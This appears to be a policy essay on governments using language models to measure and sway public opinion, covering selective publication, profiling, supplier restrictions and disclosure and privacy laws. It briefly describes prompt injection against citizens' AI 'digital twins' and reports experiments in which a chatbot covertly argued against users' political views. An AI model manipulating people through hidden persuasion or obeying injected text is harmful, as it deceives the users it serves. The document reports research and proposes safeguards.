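Everybody can see an election result, and the losers can challenge it. A government that says "our analysis shows that most people support this bill" claims some of the same authority for a figure it may have chosen from several. Jacobs and Shapiro observe that politicians already cite polls readily when the results support them.

Selective publication can make an unpopular bill look popular. Suppose 45 percent of people support a bill and each measurement has a typical error of 6 points. A single measurement has a 20 percent chance of showing a majority in favour. If officials make ten independent measurements and publish the most favourable one, the chance that it shows a majority is about 90 percent. Ten measurements of the same posts would share many of their errors, so the chance might be lower. But officials can also get a different result by changing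 the model's instructions.

Governments can also choose which questions to ask. Schnatterer and Durovic argue that governments prefer to poll on issues they have the power to act on, and have little interest in drawing attention to issues that would be expensive to address. But they found that an issue's importance to voters can override this preference. A ministry that measures support for its housing bill every day but never measures anger about rents could truthfully report that the public is on its side.

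If the figure is public, opponents can sometimes use it as well, as they did in New Zealand.

### Reading individuals instead of hearing organisations

When a trade union tells a minister that its members can't afford to heat their homes, it can also put pressure on the minister by organising a strike, endorsing another party or continuing to raise the issue after newspapers stop covering it. A program that finds the same complaint in 50,000 posts gives the minister the information without that pressure.

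The political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg made this argument about polls in *The Captive Public* in 1986. Before polling, governments learned about discontent largely from the people who organised around it, and those people could bargain. Polls let governments learn about discontent early and deal with it before anyone organised. They also turned opinion from something groups asserted into something individuals reported when asked. Reading posts partly reverses this, because people choose their own subjects. But it still treats them as separate individuals, and they may not know that the government has read what they wrote.

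Organisations such as unions can misrepresent their members, and some people don't belong to one. A carer too busy to attend meetings might be better served by a government that uses a language model to read her complaint than by a union she hasn't joined. But if ministers stopped meeting unions because a dashboard was quicker, her complaint would reach them and there would be nobody to follow it up.

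Recent writers on AI disagree about whether technology could give individuals more of a voice. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes personal "digital twins" that represent a citizen's political preferences and can act as an assistant or intermediary, so that people could take part in many more decisions than they have time to follow. The paper acknowledges that a twin must first represent its owner accurately, which simulated respondents often fail to do. It also studies prompt injection, in which somebody plants text that manipulates a model. Altering thousands of twins at once in this way would be close to stealing votes.

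David Altman, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), expects AI to make citizen-initiated referendums cheaper and more frequent by helping people draft laws and mobilise support. Because referendums are binding in many places, this would give citizens power as well as a voice. But Altman fears that AI will also weaken civil society and leave less room for deliberation, creating a system that is "more plebiscitary than deliberative, more efficient than legitimate" (quoted in Journal of Democracy's *AI’s Democracy Dilemma*). *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) also warns that using AI to replace political communication may erode representative democracy.

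Part of this disagreement is about what democracy is for. If its purpose is to give people the policies they want, an accurate reading of their preferences is most of what a government needs. The Loop's *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* presents the opposing view, that people who discuss a problem become curious about one another and try to understand opinions they don't share. Somebody who wanted no heating cap might change their mind after meeting a neighbour who wears a coat indoors. A model that recorded their opinion the day before would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that discussion could change it. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy adds that people may not feel heard if a government says it used a model to predict their views instead of asking for them.

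### What each argument assumes

These arguments are less contradictory than they look, because they make different assumptions about the data, the elections and everybody else's tools.

| Argument | Who sees the data? | How competitive are elections? | What can citizens and the opposition do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments correct mistakes sooner | The government, at least | Competitive enough to make it care | They need no tools of their own |
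| Governments concede less | Only the government | Competitive, or it would need no margin | They can't measure opinion as well |
| Governments craft their words | The government, before its rivals | Competitive enough for support to matter | They can't easily expose or answer the message |
| Governments pander | The government; voters can't see its evidence on what works | Close | They can't check the policy's results in time |
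| Governments claim a mandate | The government decides what to publish | Any level | They can't repeat the measurement |
| Reading replaces organised voice | The government | Any level, but worse where elections are weak | They lack other ways to apply pressure |

The argument that knowing opinion better makes governments more accountable depends most on real electoral competition. A government with a very safe majority can read every complaint and ignore it. Where voters can't remove their rulers at all, as in China, pressures other than elections have to hold them accountable.

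Most of the worries depend on the government knowing more than everyone else. According to Durovic and Schnatterer, most countries don't publish the polls that their governments commission. Germany has published its own since 2016, with a delay of a few months, and Canada is the only other country they know of that has committed to doing so. That delay is long enough for a government to use a result before its opponents see it.

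Language models themselves are unlikely to give a government much advantage over its opponents. An opposition party or a newspaper can label a million posts for the same $40 as a ministry, and it can use the same model to compare a minister's promises with the budget. But the government also has consultation replies it hasn't published yet, complaints to public offices and citizens' letters to ministers. An opposition party can't analyse those unless the government releases them.

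## What would more capable models change?

Claims about more capable models differ in how much evidence supports them. A claim is observed if somebody has measured or documented it, extrapolated if it applies a measured result to a stronger model or a similar setting, and speculative if nobody has tested anything close to it.

### Which limits would better models remove?

Better models should make fewer labelling errors (extrapolated). When a model misses the sarcasm in a post, the clues were often in the post itself or in that week's news, and a more capable model could use them. Some errors would remain, because people often disagree about the right label.

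Language coverage should improve too (extrapolated), although someone has to collect the text first, as the laboratory in Beijing plans to do for Uyghur and Tibetan. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes Chinese companies that monitor and steer opinion but have few staff who write foreign languages well. Language models may ease that shortage.

Governments have mostly counted written text so far. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) describes content moderation systems that analyse text, sound and pictures together (observed). A ministry with similar software could count a video rant about heating bills or a voicemail to a complaints line (extrapolated). This would include the opinions of some people who talk readily but seldom write.

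Counting posts is already so cheap that cheaper models would save a ministry little money. They would matter more for tasks that need many tokens per person, such as reading everything someone has ever posted.

Developers can reduce these four limits because all concern what a model does with material it already has. They can also test their progress against labelled examples. The other two limits concern material the government doesn't have.

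If supporters of the heating cap post more often than opponents, even a model that reads every post correctly will overstate support. A model could guess what people who don't post think, but *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites evidence that chat models' answers are closest to those of liberal, well-off, educated people. The models match underrepresented groups poorly even when researchers tell them which group to imitate (observed). Better models might close that gap (speculative), but a ministry would have to poll those groups to know whether they had.

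Reading posts more accurately doesn't help much with fear either, because frightened opponents of the government don't post their criticism. But they may still write about football, church or electric cars.

### Inferring what somebody hasn't said

Tastes and habits correlate with politics, so a model can guess a person's party from posts about other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 2,000 Reddit users, whose party they identified by whether the user was active in a Republican or a Democratic forum. They gave GPT-4o each user's comments from other forums. Using comments from a single non-political forum, it scored an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Combining its most confident guesses about each user raised the score to 0.80 (observed).

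Some of the errors cancel out when clues are combined, as in a vote among several models. If 23 independent clues each pointed to the right party 61 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 86 percent of the time. Real clues overlap, so the gain is usually smaller.

The Reddit users were easy cases in one respect, because the researchers had chosen people whose fellow partisans approved of their comments. On Debate.org, where users had stated their own party, the score for non-political arguments was 0.69. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it did better than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Current models would probably score higher (extrapolated).

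A program that knew everyone's party could still be wrong about what they think of a bill. Suppose two parties are equally popular, and 80 percent of one party's supporters want the heating cap, compared with 30 percent of the other's. Guessing from party alone, the program would be right about the cap 75 percent of the time. If it identified only 80 percent of people's parties correctly, it would be right 65 percent of the time. That might be accurate enough for choosing who gets a leaflet, but it would be a very poor basis for sending police to someone's home.

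Cost wouldn't stop a government from trying to profile its population. Suppose a cheap model reads 100 posts per person, at 50 tokens each, with 300 tokens of instructions, and writes a 200-token profile. At current prices, this costs about $0.0006 per person, which extrapolates to about $63,000 for 100 million people. Obtaining the posts would probably cost far more.

Governments can also use other data about people's behavior. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argues that powerful AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Such purchases already happen, but the idea that AI could use them to profile a whole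 population is an extrapolation.

A better model would most plausibly get around fear by inferring people's views, but whether this would work is speculative. Lee and colleagues could check their results because the users had revealed their politics. Secret opponents of a repressive government haven't, so the police would have few confirmed cases to test a program on. Clues that separate American Republicans from Democrats might not separate a loyal Chinese official from a disloyal one. People would also adapt, which the political scientist Molly Roberts calls a "cat and mouse game" in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*

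### Conversations with AI assistants

People may be franker with an AI assistant than on social media because nobody else seems to be listening, though this is speculative. Records of these conversations could therefore interest a government that wants to know what people think.

Only a small share of conversations with Claude concern politics. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. Many of the other political conversations may reveal no opinion, since someone who asks how a heating cap works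 could support it, oppose it or need the answer for homework.

Anthropic's analysis shows that an AI supplier can produce totals from private conversations (observed). A government could ask for similar totals on a bill (speculative), but there seems to be no public record of one doing so.

Governments do ask for particular users' data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, the same report for late 2025 and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page give these figures:

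| Period | Requests for content | Requests for other user data |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, though growth in users may explain part of this. Content includes what users typed and what the model answered, according to Anthropic's report, which lists only 2 content requests for the second half of 2025. Such requests are a way to monitor individuals, and they cover far too few people to measure public opinion. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to content requests.

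A government with more control over its suppliers could go further. Chinese regulations require companies to censor their models, and the political scientist Jennifer Pan gave Truex an example. She was using DeepSeek to plan relatives' visit to the Great Wall, and when the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the whole conversation disappeared. Software that deletes such conversations must first detect a political topic, and it could also keep a daily count of these detections (speculative).

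### A loop of measuring and persuading

A state could also use models to measure opinion, test messages on a simulated public, send the ones that test best, measure the reaction and start again. Each step exists in some form, but nobody has publicly documented a government running them all as one automatic system.

| Step | Current evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure opinion | Chinese monitoring reports; consultation counts in Britain and New Zealand | Observed |
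| Test messages on a simulated public | Singapore's app for rehearsing announcements | Observed, but as preparation for talking to real people |
| Send the messages | Chinese systems for managing online commentators | Observed, mostly with human operators |
| Measure the reaction and adjust automatically | No documented case | Speculative |

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, may have come closest. Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson published its leaked files in an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), the files show the company collecting social media data to profile people, then using AI personas to engage and manipulate them. GoLaxy denied developing a bot network or tools for profiling individuals (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025), and there was no public confirmation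 that the Chinese government directly controlled the company (Defense One, 2025). Ohlberg adds that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing.

Companies elsewhere sell the testing step. Electric Twin, a British company co-founded by Boris Johnson's former data adviser Ben Warner, simulates how a population would answer a question. It claims 96 percent accuracy, but Warner finds the British government hard to sell to, according to Government Transformation's *Permission to go*. CMOtech UK reports on a favourable study, but Electric Twin funded it and both authors hold shares in the company. More independent tests would help. eWEEK describes one from the Collective Intelligence Project, in which a model must predict the full spread of a real group's answers to a new question.

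Even a well-tested message may fail to change anyone's mind. Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic experiment so far, with 3,160 American voters who had already used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

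*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour instead. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had models urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament.

| Experiment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Attitude to basic income | 0.034 standard deviations |
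| | Support for paying $1,500 a month | About 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero |
| One openly persuasive conversation | Attitude to basic income | 0.36 standard deviations |
| | Support for paying $1,500 a month | 21 points |
| Conversation about a petition, first study | Signing it | 12.8 points |
| Conversation about a petition, second study | Signing it | 19.7 points |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because it was rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants in that group never encountered it. Those who did encounter the arguments shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The arguments were brief asides, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also noticed, and they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

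A stronger instruction might have had a larger effect, but users would have been more likely to notice it and might then have switched to another assistant. Switching is harder where the state controls all the popular assistants. A government in that position could argue more forcefully through them (speculative).

Open conversations seem to persuade people more than ordinary messages do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations shifted opinion 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model, and that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But the researchers paid participants to have these conversations. Pan doubts that the effects would be as large in a real election, where many campaigns compete for people's attention.

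In the petition experiments, the conversations increased signing mostly among people who already agreed with the petition, and the approaches that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. A government could therefore find it easier to get its supporters to answer a consultation than to win over its opponents (extrapolated). The count would then show more support even though nobody had changed their mind.

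A state running the loop would also struggle to tell whether it was working. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point shift in an evenly divided public, it would need to poll about 39,000 randomly chosen people before sending its messages and another 39,000 afterwards. Counting posts would be cheaper, but the state's own comments could end up in the count.

### Replacing the officials who read and report

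Rulers have long depended on subordinates to tell them what people think, and subordinates often have reasons to withhold this. According to Ohlberg, Chinese authorities treat an online outcry that gets out of control as a failure of government, with direct consequences for officials' careers. An official who learns that workers are planning a strike over unpaid wages may therefore prefer to leave the plan out of the weekly report.

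If news of a strike has to pass through four levels of government, and each passes on bad news 80 percent of the time, the top will hear about the strike 41 percent of the time. A central office that uses a model to read the workers' posts can bypass all four levels. Roberts thinks automation might reduce the problem of relying on people whose incentives differ from the government's (extrapolated).

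Local officials could respond by tampering with the posts instead of the report, using the commenting systems they already buy (extrapolated). The ruler would also come to depend on whoever writes the model's instructions, because a few lines of text can affect who counts as an opponent, as happened with New Zealand's rules for "oppose".

Officials who read what citizens write can refuse to pass on names, or tell the public what the government is doing, as Edward Snowden did. If models replace some of these officials, the government has fewer people who might do either (speculative). In an essay that Truex quotes, Amodei argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A model that reads posts removes only part of this dependence, because the government still needs people to make arrests.

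Most systems haven't reached that point. Ohlberg found that Chinese commenting systems sold as "smart" were largely tools for assigning tasks to human staff and checking their performance (observed).

### What citizens and opponents could do

The people a government is watching can use the same models. The petitions that Hackenburg and colleagues used came from real campaign groups, so the experiments also show that AI could help such groups get sympathisers to sign. By extrapolation, an opposition party could use the same method, although it would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

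Journalists could check whether a chatbot has begun to push a government's line. Velez and colleagues note that hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outsiders can regularly ask it the same questions and look for political changes in the answers. Barez and colleagues want researchers to build tools that protect people directly, such as software that scrambles faces on a phone in real time. They acknowledge that these tools are still too slow and could stop working whenever the surveillance software is updated.

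Machine-written posts could also make everybody's counts of public opinion less reliable. Using a cheap model and 300 tokens of instructions per post, writing a million 50-token posts would cost about $55, not much more than the $40 to label them. Pan points out that models make information easier to sort but also produce far more of it, and says nobody knows which effect will be larger.

### Limits set by suppliers

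A company can refuse to let a government use its model for certain purposes, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

According to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*, the department replied that it doesn't conduct domestic surveillance and that private companies can't dictate how the military uses their systems. In the department's view, elected governments and the law should set the limits. Amodei answered that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

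In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company sued. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided on the request as of 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

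OpenAI accepted a contract with the Department of War and then added its own limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the department may not use its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the department has bought. The wording in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) is narrower, because it bars "intentionally" using the system this way and "deliberate" monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that these two words could greatly weaken the protection, since the department might collect data on Americans incidentally. A program that counts opinions can collect such data incidentally if it takes in account names along with the posts.

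As well as banning the users who wanted help with monitoring tools, OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement in February 2026, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

These cases show that suppliers can set limits, and that a government may punish them for it (observed). But a supplier can withhold only its own model. Free models label political text almost as well as the best commercial ones, so a supplier's refusal would barely hinder a ministry trying to count posts. A refusal might be a bigger obstacle to a ministry assembling profiles from many kinds of records, if that requires the strongest models (speculative).

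Governments can also put a system to a new use after it is delivered. Moscow's metro introduced a system that lets passengers pay with their faces, and police have reportedly used it to identify people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before the next one (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). The researchers whose study Bernard summarises want safeguards built into the technology itself, because rules about how officials may use a system can change after they have bought it.

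## Which rules would keep opinion measurement answerable to citizens?

A law can cover every model a government uses, while a supplier can only refuse the use of its own. Few laws mention measuring opinion with language models. The closest ones deal with polls, official records or personal data, and most predate the technology.

### Making governments publish what they learn

Canada has unusually detailed rules on government polling. The Government of Canada's *Library and Archives of Canada Act* (2004) requires a department that pays a contractor for opinion research to send a written report to the national archive within six months of collecting the data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on the Management of Communications and Federal Identity* (2025) requires the report to state what the contract cost and how the department expects to use the results. Departments may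 not research voting intentions or how people rate parties and their leaders, and they must suspend most opinion research during federal election campaigns.

These limits make it harder for a government to use public money to work out how little it needs to concede to stay in power, but they don't prevent it, because a department can still ask how people in each region feel about a heating cap.

The duty to publish probably doesn't cover social media analysis. The Government of Canada's *Defining public opinion research* excludes "secondary data analysis", which usually means analysing data that already exist, and its examples are surveys, interviews and focus groups. Its definition, the planned gathering of opinion-based information, does sound broad enough to include posts, but even if posts counted, the law applies only to contracted research. Library and Archives Canada's *Search for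 a public opinion research report* confirms that the public collection leaves out internal reports.

A department that pays a pollster to question 1,000 people about the cap therefore has to hand over a report, but it apparently doesn't have to if its own staff give a million posts to a language model. The directive tells departments to monitor the "public environment" but doesn't require them to publish what they find.

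*Social Media Monitoring in the Government of Canada* (Dybka, 2024) describes interviews with 71 participants in 2022 and counts 31 departments that monitored social media, often with a commercial tool called Meltwater. Several participants valued monitoring because formal opinion research was slow, expensive and tightly controlled. Strict rules on polls may therefore push departments towards a less representative method that they can keep private. Staff usually looked for spikes in conversation and then read the most influential posts, which mostly came from journalists, politicians and organised groups who already had the government's attention.

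Germany publishes the polls of its federal press office, the Bundespresseamt, after a few months, but other federal bodies buy polls too. A government answer to a parliamentary question lists 16 polling institutes for 2025 alone. The press office has been fairly quick to release older results on request. In 2022 it took about a month to give a researcher the full figures from polls going back to 2013, free of charge (Bundespresseamt, 2022). In May 2021 it took one day to release its weekly opinion reports for the first 13 weeks of that year, but these left out the most recent month, which would have been the most useful to an opposition party.

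British ministers can withhold polls that relate to the "formulation or development" of policy, unless the public interest favours release. In June 2019 Tommy Sheppard, a Scottish National Party MP, asked the Cabinet Office for its polling on the strength of the Union between the United Kingdom's four nations. The government published the contracts and about £265,000 of spending, but refused to release the results. Sheppard argued that the government had already settled its policy on the Union, so the polls could only help to promote it.

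A tribunal agreed with Sheppard in 2021, but the Upper Tribunal set that decision aside in *The Cabinet Office v The Information Commissioner* (2024). A new tribunal would have to weigh the public interest, nearly five years after the request. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case, the judge thought the polling also related to smaller policies that were still in development. Almost any opinion figure relates to some policy that might change, so a ministry could use the same argument to withhold a daily count of posts.

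A fixed deadline avoids this problem, but Canada's six months is too long for constant measurement. A government that measured opinion daily would have about 180 readings before it had to hand over the first one. A better rule would set a deadline of a few weeks and cover any estimate of opinion, whether it came from a pollster or a ministry's own software. Ministries should also have to list each question when they start measuring, so they can't measure ten times and publish only the most favourable result.

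Without such a duty, disclosure depends on persistence and luck. According to Durovic and Schnatterer, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, commissioned 300 polls between June 2017 and March 2021, and the public learned this only because journalists revealed it.

### Letting outsiders check the figures

Publishing a figure doesn't help much if nobody can tell how the government produced it. The Government of Canada's *Public Opinion Research Contract Regulations* (2007) require survey contractors to report everything another researcher would need to repeat the work. The regulations don't mention language models, but most of their requirements have an obvious equivalent for opinion estimates from these models.

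| What Canada requires for a survey | Equivalent for a count of posts or replies |
|---|---|
| The questions | The full prompt, and the name and version of the model |
| The sampling procedure | Platforms, search terms, dates and rules for deleting duplicates |
| The margin of error | Error rates from a random hand-labelled sample, for each language and group |
| Full tables of results | Totals for every label, including "unclear" |
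| A statement on how far the findings apply to a wider audience | A warning that people who post or reply may not resemble the public |

No country seems to require all of this when a language model does the counting. Britain comes closer than most. It tells central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, and DSIT has published one for Consult, its tool for sorting consultation replies. The record names the model (GPT-4o), explains each step and says the code is open to anyone.

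The record also includes an early test of Consult. Two policy advisers labelled 200 replies to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided which labels were right. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the other two advisers. According to the record, Consult performed about as well as one of the two, but it scored lower than both. DSIT points out that this score gives no credit for partly correct answers. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because DSIT published the numbers, which is a good argument for registers.

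The record is also out of date. It shows no update since 14 May 2025 and still lists Consult as having a limited number of test users, though the tool has since sorted evidence for the Independent Water Commission. A bigger problem is that the record describes the tool rather than individual counts. People who replied to a consultation can't look up the prompt or the error rate behind the summary of their reply. A register could fix both problems by requiring an entry for every published count.

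Information requests can fill such gaps, but often too late. They led New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation to release its prompts. In *Use of AI and data privacy when processing submissions*, Thompson asked the same ministry on 6 June 2025 where the submissions had been processed and whether anyone had removed personal details first. The ministry extended its deadline for replying to 15 August, 12 weeks after the bill's first reading. To challenge the count, critics needed this information on the day the ministry published the count.

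The best check is for someone else to repeat the count from the original text. US law requires federal agencies to put public comments on proposed rules online as far as practicable. In the net neutrality case, this allowed an outside researcher to separate uniquely worded comments from the millions of copies. But the Federal Communications Commission also published names and addresses, including those of people who had never sent a comment, and any agency could use such a file as a list of critics. A safer rule would require agencies to publish the text without names and let approved researchers contact a random sample of senders. Staff would also have to remove identifying details from the text, such as a description of a rare illness.

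### Keeping names out of the count

EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that sensitive data include information from which somebody could infer sensitive facts, so an "against" label next to an account name would almost certainly count. The exceptions include explicit consent, laws that serve a substantial public interest, and information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves.

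The last exception does not let a government read every public post. The European Data Protection Supervisor banned EASO's monitoring even though the posts were available online, under a regulation for EU institutions that closely resembles the general law. The law therefore covers aggregate monitoring if officials see names along the way. Enforcement was slow, however, and staff had been reading posts for about two years before the ban.

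The rules are looser for police. An EU directive lets them process data on political opinions, with safeguards, where this is "strictly necessary". National security falls outside EU data protection law altogether. Citizens can also turn to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not part of the EU, but this is slow. British police kept records of demonstrations attended by John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner with no convictions. He asked them to delete the records in 2010 and won his case at the court in 2019, when he was 94. The court noted that data on political opinions deserve extra protection and that the police had no firm limit on how long they could keep them.

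The EU's AI Act adds little protection against opinion monitoring. It bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, but not from text. Its limits on emotion recognition also apply only to biometric data, so they don't cover sentiment analysis of posts. Police tools that profile people during criminal investigations count as high-risk, so they need testing, records and human oversight. Systems that simply count opinions aren't on the high-risk list, and the act exempts systems used only for defence or national security. If EASO had used a language model to write its reports, the act's bans probably wouldn't have stopped it.

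The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, such as free speech, unless a statute or the person authorises the record or it is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents. An anonymous total isn't a record about a person, so the act lets agencies count opinions once they have deleted the names.

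Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In 2004 the FBI wrote a memo about Antiwar.com, a news site that had published an FBI watch list. In 2019 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ordered the bureau to delete the memo because it was no longer relevant to any authorised investigation. An appeals court in Washington had ruled in 1996 that a record has to be relevant only when an agency collects it. Under that ruling, ICE could keep its file on a critic even after deciding that the person posed no threat.

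Privacy laws also depend on officials knowing about them. Canadian departments are supposed to assess the privacy risks of any activity likely to involve personal information. Only two of the departments in Dybka's study had completed an assessment of their social media monitoring, and Dybka judged that 20 were breaking Canada's Privacy Act. Many officials didn't know about the requirement, and some thought that users had accepted monitoring when they agreed to a platform's terms. Departments often copied posts word for word into reports or linked to them, so anyone who received a report could find the poster's profile.

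A simple technical rule would prevent much of this. Software could replace each account name with a random code, use the codes to count every account once, and then delete the codes and the posts, apart from a small sample for checking. Reports would contain only totals and paraphrases, and would have to leave out very small groups. If three people in a village replied to a consultation and the dashboard showed that all three opposed the bill, their neighbours could probably work out who they were.

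### Recent proposals

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Stop the Chill*, which urged Congress to bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The advocacy group argues that such tools flag people for their viewpoints rather than their actions. It cites cases under administrations of both parties, including a US Postal Service programme that in March 2021 tracked posts about protests from right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram.

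The ban would let health agencies study doubts about vaccines, which seems sensible, but its wording could leave gaps. The Postal Service could have followed the same protests using keyword searches instead of sentiment analysis. An agency could also claim that its software detects "threats" or stance, or that it monitors a list of 5,000 accounts rather than a whole population. A better test would be whether the agency, without specific evidence of a crime, keeps a record that links a person to an opinion.

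Other proposals target the companies that sell monitoring tools. ASPI's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* recommends that democracies restrict exports of surveillance and opinion-shaping technology, and that human rights checks be applied across AI supply chains, especially to vendors of sentiment analysis and "public opinion management tools". Export limits might slow governments that buy foreign systems, but they would have done little about the Qianyue tool that OpenAI described, because it relied mostly on a free model.

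German politicians planned to abolish the federal freedom of information law but dropped the idea after campaigners protested, according to heise online's *Freedom of Information*. Two states, Bavaria and Lower Saxony, have no such law of their own.

### Would disclosure help people game the count?

If a ministry published its prompt while a consultation was still open, campaign groups could use it to influence how their submissions were classified. A group that had seen New Zealand's instructions, for example, could have put one of the phrases that counted as opposition in every template. But a group can get the same result without seeing the prompt by having its members write "I oppose this bill". Inventing senders is a more serious fraud, and knowing the prompt doesn't make it much easier.

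Publishing search terms is riskier. If a government announced that it was counting posts containing "heating" and "cap", anyone could inflate the count by posting those words.

A ministry can keep people from exploiting its method, and officials from changing it after seeing the result, by committing to the method in advance and revealing it later. Before the count begins, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the prompt and search terms, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character. After the count, it publishes the full text so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint.

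Governments also object that ministers need privacy to consider their options. In the Sheppard case, the Cabinet Office argued that releasing polling early would stop ministers and officials from discussing policy frankly. This is a good reason to protect officials' advice, and perhaps to delay publishing a poll for a few weeks, but a poor reason to withhold the figures for years, because they describe public opinion rather than that advice.

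### Would strict limits deprive governments of useful warnings?

Most warnings, such as those about vaccine rumours or uncleared snow, don't require names. EASO's reports may have helped countries prepare for arrivals, so the ban probably did harm. Parliament could have dealt with this by giving the agency a legal basis with strict limits on what staff could see and keep.

A threat to kill an official is different, because police have to find the person who made it. The law could allow them to identify the author of a specific threat with a judge's approval, and require them to delete everything else they collected. Police would then miss some attackers who never make an explicit threat but whose older posts, read together, might have revealed the danger. The limit still seems justified because searching for such people would flag so many harmless ones, though someone who puts more weight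 on preventing rare attacks could reasonably disagree.

### Do rules restrain the governments that pose the greatest risk?

These rules restrain authoritarian governments least, because publication duties and privacy laws need independent courts, journalists or regulators to enforce them, and authoritarian governments weaken those institutions first. China's government writes its own rules on monitoring, and its courts won't stop the police from keeping a file on a petitioner.

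Elected governments can also break the rules. The number of Canadian departments doing so emerged only through a doctoral researcher's interviews, which suggests that nobody with the power to stop them had been checking. Regular inspections would help, as would giving a regulator the power to halt a programme, a power the European Data Protection Supervisor used against EASO.

Rules still matter in a democracy that might later elect an abusive government. A new government can repeal a ban on using a list of critics and begin using the list the next day. But if earlier governments had deleted the names after each count, the new one would have to build the list from scratch, and people would have some time to notice and object.
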